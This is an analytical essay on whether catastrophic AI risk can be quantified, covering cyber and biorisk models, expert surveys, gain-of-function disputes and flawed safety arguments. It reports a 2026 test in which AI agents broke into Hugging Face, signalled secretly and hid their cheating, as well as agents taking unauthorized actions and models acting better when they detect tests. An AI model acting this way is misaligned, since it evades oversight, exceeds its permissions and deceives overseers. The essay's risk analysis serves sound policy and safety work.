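Multiplying the best guesses gives a risk of 0.9% a year, but the average of all the simulated results is about 3%, because a few very bad combinations raise it. Under a 1% limit, a company with the same evidence would pass if it reported the product of its best guesses and fail if it reported the average. A regulator who sets a risk threshold therefore has to specify which of the two figures it applies to.

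A more detailed model doesn't necessarily narrow the range of estimates. Experts find a small, specific step easier to judge, and they can link it to a particular test of what AI can do. But each added step ties the model more closely to one route, and attackers may take another. Experts may also picture different attacks when they judge the separate steps, in which case the final figure doesn't correspond to any attack they had in mind.

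### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the SaferAI method to nine kinds of attack. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios, so the team kept only those that were realistic, had precedents or gave AI an obvious role. Attackers ranged from amateurs to well-funded state agencies.

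The team took the figures for a world without AI from past attacks and threat reports, and had a specialist check each scenario. As a test, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but he was only one reviewer, and he had real attacks to compare the figures with.

Figures for a world with AI are much harder to find. The team used two sets of cybersecurity exercises, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. For each of several tasks, experts imagined an AI model that could reliably do that task and all the easier ones, but nothing harder. They then estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write a certain kind of malware. When a better model comes out, anyone can then read off a new risk estimate without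 asking the experts again.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could do every task in both sets. AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, though the most important of these factors varied by scenario. There was no consistent sign that AI helped beginners more than professionals, or the reverse. A standard catalogue divides a cyberattack into 14 stages, and AI helped most with gaining entry, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

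Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable, so the method's estimates are least certain for the models that worry people most.

The team also used language models in place of experts, to cover more scenarios. The models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their estimates of the increase in quantities and of total risk were lower, and were given with more confidence. If the models also gave lower estimates than experts would have in the scenarios that no human panel assessed, the finding of uplift in seven out of nine scenarios could be too low. It could also be wrong in some other way, since there is nothing to check it against.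 Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they say they published to help experts find where they disagree.

### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can give the wrong answer when the same cause affects several of them. Suppose a tenth of the groups attempting an attack are skilled and succeed at each of three steps nine times out of ten, while the rest always fail. An expert who considers each step separately would estimate a 9% chance of success at each, and multiplying the three gives 0.07%. But 7.3% of attacks would succeed, a hundred times as many, because any group that gets past the first step is one of the skilled ones. The error disappears if the expert estimates the chance of success at each step only for groups that have passed the earlier ones, but few people can do that reliably.

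*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists and finds that most current models assume without justification that the steps are independent. Allowing for dependence takes a lot of information, because any two uncertain quantities in a model might be related. A model with five such quantities has ten pairs to consider, and a model with ten quantities has forty-five.

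SaferAI's scenarios have been compared with a proposal to set thresholds using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Each item in the diagram has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Because the items are connected, new evidence about one changes the estimates for the others.

A hypothetical attack on the power grid shows how this could work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI model gives attackers serious help. If it does, the yearly risk of an attack that causes $100 billion in damage is 0.9%. If it doesn't, the risk stays at 0.05%. Before any testing, the yearly risk is 0.2 × 0.9% + 0.8 × 0.05%, or 0.22%. Now suppose a test flags 80% of models that would give serious help and 10% of those that wouldn't. If the test flags the model, the chance of serious help rises to two in three, and the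 yearly risk rises to about 0.6%. If the model passes, the risk falls to about 0.09%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the developer could release the model after a pass, but a flag would trigger a pause or an audit.

A network can also include defences, such as better backup power, and show how much risk they offset. But experts have to supply every probability in its tables, and the number soon becomes unmanageable. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also has no loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Two teams that draw different diagrams of the same danger may struggle to compare their results. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the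 term and that specialists haven't agreed on what would qualify.

### Looking for routes that nobody has modelled

An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe covers only the kinds of attack included in it, however precise it is. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically, and what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. It is therefore easy to leave out a whole route to catastrophe.

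*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives up some precision to search more widely for risks, a priority it describes as "a mediocre answer to the right question". It starts from the method nuclear engineers use, which works because a reactor consists of parts with known functions and failure rates. A language model has no such parts. It can also fail in ways its designers never considered, and its strengths can cause failures as well as its weaknesses.

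Assessors work through a list of what the AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they imagine it at the highest level that is plausible for the system and ask what harm would then become possible. They trace each danger forward from the system to the harm, and also backward from the harm to what would have to go wrong first. The simplest version of the calculation has three steps:

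P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm results, if someone misuses it)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 2% and 1%, the result is 1 in 10,000.

The assessors choose from nine likelihood bands instead of having to give exact figures like these. The bands run from "between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10" to below one in a trillion. Assessors also choose from six levels of harm, up to a global catastrophe, and a table converts each combination of likelihood and harm into a risk level from 0 to 9. Britain's National Risk Register uses a similar grid to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Assessors must also write down their evidence and assumptions so that critics can see which ones to challenge. If members of a team still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate.

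This is a sensible way to find neglected dangers, but its main result is hard to compare with a risk threshold because the report card shows the highest risk level of any scenario instead of adding the scenarios up. An AI system with 50 separate routes to the same harm, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, gets the same level as a system with one such route, although its total risk is nearly 5%. A second table counts the scenarios in each band, so a regulator could work out a rough total, as long as the routes don't overlap too much. When the paper appeared, the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing.

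### Experts on pandemics

Asking experts for the final probability avoids this multiplication. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies how well people predict events, did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with a strong record in forecasting, for the probability of an epidemic that humans cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000 people.

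The median specialist put the probability at 0.3% a year without further advances in AI, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept such models under their own control and protected them against misuse, and governments also made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Over five years, the three figures come to about 1.5%, 7% and 2%.

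These conditional questions are more useful to a regulator than a single forecast because someone can check whether the condition has come true. Most of the specialists expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but a test in 2025 suggested that the best model already had.

The fivefold increase may not be due to AI alone. Specialists who imagined AI this capable may also have imagined a later year, when laboratory equipment is cheaper and more people know how to use it. The drop to 0.4% depends on every part of the package working, including rules that some countries might not adopt. Still, the specialists evidently thought ordinary measures could remove most of the added danger, and that finding is more useful in practice than the exact percentages.

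### The 272 experts and the 10% figure

A newer survey covers many more kinds of harm and gives much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

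The survey divided AI risk into 24 categories, from fraud and discrimination to AI systems with goals that conflict with human goals. Each expert rated only the categories they knew about and spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The ratings covered the five years up to late 2030.

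On average, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more in 18 of the 24 categories if governments and companies carried on as they were. They also gave estimates for a world with "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards.

| Category | Chance of catastrophe within five years | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
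| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Developers racing each other | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with safeguards, five categories stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The survey's description of the safeguards was deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing system.

At a constant rate, 21.5% over five years is 4.7% a year, about three times the pandemic specialists' highest figure. But a catastrophe in this survey doesn't have to kill anyone, because a financial loss of $100 billion also counts. That is a small fraction of the value of a million deaths, which would be £2 trillion at the £2 million per death in the British safety example. Cybercrime already costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year by some estimates. An expert who attributed a modest share of that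 to AI over five years could reach $100 billion without expecting any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm in a level may not be equally bad.

The survey's estimates for each category can't be added together to get an overall probability of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely, but the figure could be close to 10% if they all described the same few disasters. The survey didn't ask for a combined probability, and some categories clearly overlap. For example, a model that helps to design a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

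The choice of experts probably raised the numbers too. Some had put themselves forward, and people who specialise in a danger tend to give it a high probability. In earlier research, specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme events than good general forecasters did. The published margin of error for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, covers chance variation in the panel's average but doesn't correct for any of this.

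The survey is better evidence about priorities. The experts estimated that safeguards would reduce the danger from AI races by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by much less. Several explained that the companies building AI are also best placed to profit from it. The 10% figure shows that many informed people are seriously worried, but it would be a mistake to use it in a risk budget for events that kill a million people.

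### Extinction

The best-known surveys on human extinction date from 2022 and 2023, so they predate today's models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, estimated risks and tried to persuade each other over several months. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't.

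| Who estimated | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power, mostly without a date | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| The worried group | Existential catastrophe because of AI by 2100 | 20% |
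| The unworried group | The same | 0.12% |

The two groups in the third project started at 25% and 0.1%, and weeks of reading and argument hardly changed their estimates. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the other group's. If a government set its limit for the risk of extinction at 1% over the century, it could approve or forbid the same technology depending on which group's estimate it used.

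The AI researchers' median estimate was 5% when the question covered any advance in AI, but 10% when it covered only people's inability to control advanced AI. The narrower danger can't be more likely than the wider one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the narrower wording evidently doubled the median.

Smaller harms are more likely, and definitions of catastrophe vary enormously. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the percentages in their own survey. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

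### What testers can count

Nuclear regulators can check their risk estimates against near misses, without waiting for a meltdown. If a plant loses its outside power while one of its backup generators is under repair, analysts take both failures as given and calculate how likely the remaining equipment was to fail as well. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce ten such events, each of which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a damaged core. Together they amount to 0.01 expected accidents, or about one per 100,000 reactor-years. If a plant's own risk assessment puts the rate at one per million reactor-years, the assessment needs to be re-examined.

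AI testers have started to collect something similar. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported how often AI agents took unauthorized actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running programs or using websites. The testers gave agents the same tasks many times in simulated environments and counted the runs in which an agent did something unauthorized. The rates were far from negligible and differed between models.

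Measuring how often an AI agent oversteps in tests is progress, because a frequency doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the future and other testers can repeat the experiment. But nobody has a list of the barriers between an unsanctioned action and a million deaths, with rough failure rates for each, like the one a nuclear analyst has when studying a near miss. Suppose an agent oversteps in exactly 5% of runs, and three more things have to go wrong before people die on that scale. If each has a chance somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the final probability lies between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20 billion per run, and measuring the 5% more accurately would not narrow that range.

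Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. Testers often design tasks to tempt the agent or switch off its safeguards, and both can make the rate higher than it would be among customers. Some models may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised this problem and welcomed more realistic tests, such as those in the Institute's simulated computer networks.

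An agent that does nothing dangerous in testing may still do so often once it is widely used. If it never takes a certain dangerous action in 1,000 runs, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If people use the agent a million times a day, a rate near that limit would mean about 3,000 dangerous actions a day.

Records of real incidents don't depend on an artificial setting, but they are incomplete. Companies have reasons not to disclose failures, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether an attacker used AI. The worst harms may not have happened yet, and several years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low.

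Experiments can measure uplift directly. Researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model, let another group work without it, and compare how many in each complete a task that an attacker would need to do. The results fill the "without AI" and "with AI" columns of a risk model. These studies are expensive, and newer models soon make them out of date. But they are becoming more necessary because, as attackers everywhere adopt AI, current crime figures will no longer show what attackers could have done without it.

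## Whether AI risk can be meaningfully quantified

Switzerland told the European Court of Human Rights that there was no established method for calculating its carbon budget, and the court replied that Switzerland should at least have tried. A government could make the same argument about AI more convincingly. The Swiss dispute was about how to divide a quantity that scientists can measure, whereas AI experts disagree about the size of the risk, and their estimates sometimes differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

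How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on what it is for. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills a million people. If every credible estimate lies between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5, the regulator can refuse the model despite the tenfold disagreement, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the limit. If the estimates run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5, they don't help, because they fall on both sides of the limit. A risk that nobody can estimate precisely may therefore still have usable bounds, and anyone who objects to numerical limits has to show that even these can't be established.

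### No precedent, no theory and scattered guesses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They object to governments relying on probabilities that nobody can justify, though not in principle to putting a probability on a one-off event. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by forbidding companies to release a model openly, owes those who lose out an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough.

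A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Motor insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. People estimating the risk of human extinction from AI have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

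A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. With AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and no comparable theory covers either.

The remaining way to estimate the risk is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even after months of argument, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph.

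Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that track records can't settle who is right. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. Being 95% sure of seeing the accurate forecaster score better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So many are needed because the exaggeration affects only about one forecast in a hundred and barely lowers the score each time. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives a penalty that no later forecasts can offset, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to round up.

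The argument against quantifying AI risk is strong for extinction but weaker for smaller catastrophes. Analysts can draw on some record of smaller events, such as criminal attacks on power companies and virus leaks from laboratories. There are fewer precedents for events with higher death tolls, and nobody can say exactly how high the toll must be before the record becomes useless. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasts of AI's economic effects or its progress on specific tasks can help governments.

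In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Aryeh Englander asks whether uncertainty about the risk is also a reason not to assume it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low. They want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander sensibly adds that the policies should also do good if it is high.

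### Dangers that nobody has listed

Analysts can't list every way an AI model might cause harm, though they nearly can for a nuclear reactor. If one way of misusing a model is blocked, an attacker will try another.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may produce a lower bound on risk, because analysts add up only the scenarios they have modelled. Most models also describe one attack on one fixed defence, although a real intrusion can last for weeks while both sides change tactics. For cyberattacks, analysts can start from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but no such catalogue exists for biological weapons or loss of control. No one can check the results the way an insurer checks a flood model against past floods, because the purpose of the modelling is to prevent the events that would test it.

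A lower bound still has a use. Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year and the modelled scenarios add up to 0.06%. If they make up somewhere between a fifth and all of the true risk, the total is between 0.06% and 0.3%, and the developer can't claim to have met the limit. But if the modelled scenarios add up to 0.2%, the model fails, and adding the missing scenarios could only make the result worse. A regulator can therefore use a lower bound to stop a release but not to approve one. (This assumes that the analysts haven't exaggerated the scenarios they did include.)

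Some critics of AI alarm think the list is easier to write than it looks. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that new risks usually resemble old ones. It discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Human hackers have used many of these methods for decades, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its products. Each step could have been listed in advance. But knowing that hackers use such methods is very different from predicting that a group of agents will combine them against a company unconnected to the test.

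Regulators can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting escape instead of harm, as the panel on Martian soil did. There are fewer ways for an agent to get out of a test environment, or for a thief to steal a model, than for either to then cause a disaster. Engineers can also test the barriers. This approach works only before a model is released, because afterwards the company wants the public to have access to it.

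### When the analysis itself is wrong

An expert who calculates a very small probability has assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that drops this assumption:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that", and "sound" and "flawed" refer to the expert's argument. The expert's report supplies only P(catastrophe | sound). Suppose that figure is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. Then

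P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would barely change it.

The chance that a risk estimate contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and retraction catches only the errors that somebody notices. A risk estimate can be flawed because the underlying theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone makes an arithmetic mistake. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of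 one form of lithium.

The paper's main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety study for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The study did contain an error. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived similar natural collisions, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but the people who switched on the collider didn't know that the flaw would turn out not to matter.

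According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that he had made a mistake was many orders of magnitude larger. The written analysis wisely gave no probability.

Flaws in a risk analysis matter most when the reported risk is tiny. If an analyst puts the risk at 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly changes the estimate. Flaws matter for AI because, although many risk estimates are in whole percentages, the proposed limits are often tiny, and a developer has to show that the risk is below the limit.

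If a developer's safety argument has a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were, the overall risk is at least 1 in 2,000, however small the developer's own estimate. A single argument of that quality cannot meet Stuart Russell's proposed limit of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. A regulator who adopted his limit and enforced it strictly would be banning frontier AI, at least for now. Russell might accept that result, but the regulator should be open about the limit amounting to a ban.

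A risk estimate is more reliable when several independent arguments support it. CERN's physicists argued that any black hole their collider made would evaporate. If black holes didn't evaporate, they argued, they should at least keep their electric charge, and dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. Even if both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If an AI developer had three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed, all three would fail only once in 8,000 cases. If the risk were 1 in 100 when all three failed, the total risk would be about 1 in 800,000. But a 1 in 100 chance that all three shared a flaw, for instance because the model detected the safety tests and behaved well in them, would raise the total to about 1 in 10,000.

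Narayanan and Kapoor take the problem of flawed models as further evidence that the numbers are guesses, because no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. That is true, but rejecting a claim of 10⁻⁹ takes only a rough guess and little confidence in the method. In the paper's example, the correction raises the risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Someone 90% sure the correction is a mistake should still put the risk at about 10⁻⁷.

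### Two estimates for one virus

Experts on laboratory-made flu viruses had accident data, but they still disagreed about the risk by a factor of millions. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two laboratories made versions that spread more easily between mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, an American advisory board asked the laboratories not to publish the details, in case someone used them to make a weapon. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months.

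The dispute then turned to laboratory accidents. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) used an infection rate of 0.2% a year, based on four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at American laboratories. Under simple models, the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak was between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the infection rate by that chance gives a risk of a global outbreak of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

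Lipsitch and Inglesby expected such a pandemic to kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Their article originally gave the lower figure as 2 million, an arithmetical slip of the kind that Ord and colleagues describe. They corrected it two months later in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015), but a later ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, still quotes the old figure.

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two teams that made the viruses, used the same accident data to calculate that his work would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is about 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, explains that his staff were experienced, worked in pairs when handling animals, kept the experiments inside sealed cabinets, wore masks and were vaccinated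 against the strain. At a symposium in December 2014, he had said he would rather have no numbers than ridiculous ones.

American laboratories reported no accidental infections with the most dangerous viruses between 2004 and 2010. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that a clean record is still consistent with a risk of up to three divided by the number of laboratory-years. For a record of 2,044 laboratory-years, that is 0.15% a year, not far below the 0.2% they had started from. They added that high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan had had accidents, and that laboratories worldwide usually underreport them.

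Fouchier's laboratory may well have been much safer than average. But suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument was flawed, perhaps because the vaccine worked less well than he thought, and that the risk would then be Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 1 in 10,000. The formula above then gives a risk of about 1 in 10 million a year, which is more than 3,000 times his estimate and a thousandth of their lowest figure.

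An outside assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific narrowed the gap. It put the yearly chance that an accident in such research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That paper doubles the figure to include deliberate misuse and quadruples it to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. The range is wide, but even its lower end is a serious risk for research that might kill millions of people.

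In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. Officials were able to act while the risk estimates were still millions of times apart, and they did not adopt a numerical limit even when a better estimate was available.

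A limit for each laboratory would also have missed the combined risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) notes that 14 laboratories were working on such modified bird flu viruses in 2017. If each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, the total risk would have been 0.14% to 1.4% a year.

### A reason to report a low number

Fouchier was assessing his own research, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly called for it to stop, so both sides had a stake in the result. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct the official assessment, as in peer review.

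A numerical limit makes this problem worse, because a company that has to stay below it has a strong reason to produce a low estimate, as NASA's managers did with the Space Shuttle. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this.

The proposed remedies include checks by the regulator and a requirement to use several outside assessors. A company could also split a danger into stages and give each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much AI helps with the idea, and four others would each consider one of the remaining stages, which are obtaining the organism, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to aim for a particular total. But if all five lower their estimates by a third, which would not seem outrageous, the total falls by 87% because the estimates are multiplied together. Splitting the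 work therefore helps only if the assessors are independent of the company, which probably means that the regulator should choose them.

Ord and colleagues suggest using two opposing teams that take turns criticising each other's work. One tries to assess the risk objectively, and the other tries to show that the danger is real. This takes more resources than an ordinary review, but it gives someone a reason to look for scenarios that everyone else has missed.

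They also recommend testing a risk model on smaller, more frequent harms. Suppose a developer's model implies one serious misuse incident every ten years, and three happen in the first year. If the model were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 6,500. The regulator would then have good grounds to reject the developer's figure for catastrophes as well, before any catastrophe occurred. The test depends on companies reporting incidents, which they have reasons not to do.

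Forecasts can also be biased toward overestimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and that giving a high estimate has become a way for AI safety researchers to signal commitment. Replacing a company's staff with outside experts who all come from that community could just replace one bias with another.

### When extinction outweighs everything else

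Critics in autumn 2026 were more concerned with the size of the harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that once a risk calculation includes human extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems justified. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future people, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million expected lives, although nobody could detect so small a change. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God. They worry even when the calculation includes only people alive today, because a 1% risk could still seem to justify stopping AI development on very little evidence.

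A regulator who considers only extinction can also set aside other serious dangers. The Breakthrough Journal essay cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause extinction, because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, or even billions.

But extinction dominates the calculation only if someone multiplies the probability by the number of deaths, and a limit on probability doesn't require that. A government can set a limit for events that kill at least a million people, which includes extinction. It would still consider the number of deaths when choosing the limit, and would probably want a lower one for larger disasters. But it can make that choice once, in public, and take into account the downsides of being too strict.

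Ord and colleagues consider a related worry, that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that it has no plausible way to do so, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. A danger should count only if someone can describe how it would happen. An AI-assisted pandemic easily passes this test. The RAND study also suggests that AI might cause extinction by secretly producing enormous quantities of potent greenhouse gases, which is much harder to believe.

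The Homeland Security Newswire article asks AI experts to show the discipline of the physicists who investigated in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. That is fair, and people will soon be able to check whether Amodei was right. But a developer who says the chance of disaster is below one in a billion is also making an extraordinary claim.

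A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times in October 2026 as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, cites several major reports as evidence that experts don't agree on the extinction scenarios. That is a good reason not to treat extinction as likely, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, since the experts haven't agreed on that either.

### What a rough estimate can decide

If precise estimates are impossible, a developer can report a range. The regulator would approve a release only if the whole range was below the limit, and refuse it if the whole range was above. The developer should also report the average, because it gives the overall chance of a catastrophe. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the chance of a catastrophe next year is about 5%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of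 magnitude, and he prefers to show the whole distribution. The range does add information, because it shows that further research could change the estimate a great deal.

The bounds are more useful for some dangers than for others. For cyberattacks, analysts have records of attackers, attempts and losses, so they can realistically set a rough upper bound, with an allowance for attack routes they have not listed. For loss of control, they have no record of catastrophes and no complete list of the ways one could happen, so an upper bound is still mostly a matter of opinion.

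Several estimates are better than one if they are independent. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the results agree, confidence should rise, and if they don't, analysts can see which assumption is responsible. But experts' estimates can also converge without new evidence. When nobody will know the true answer for decades, organisers of forecasting tournaments sometimes reward people for predicting each other's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that later participants can stay close to the published figures from the last tournament.

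Relative risk is easier to judge than absolute risk. Two risk models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks and still rank two safeguards in the same order. Such comparisons are enough to decide what to fix first, but not to decide when a system is safe enough. A rule that allowed each new AI model to be up to 10% riskier than the last would permit almost seven times the original risk after 20 releases.

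When the range of risk estimates includes the limit, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor would place it on those who want restrictions, while Russell and Häggström would place it on developers. The collider at CERN shows how heavy a developer's burden could be. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, out of the 6.5 billion people then alive, in return for the collider's science. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of destroying the Earth if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown this and wanted more analysis, but CERN still switched the collider on.

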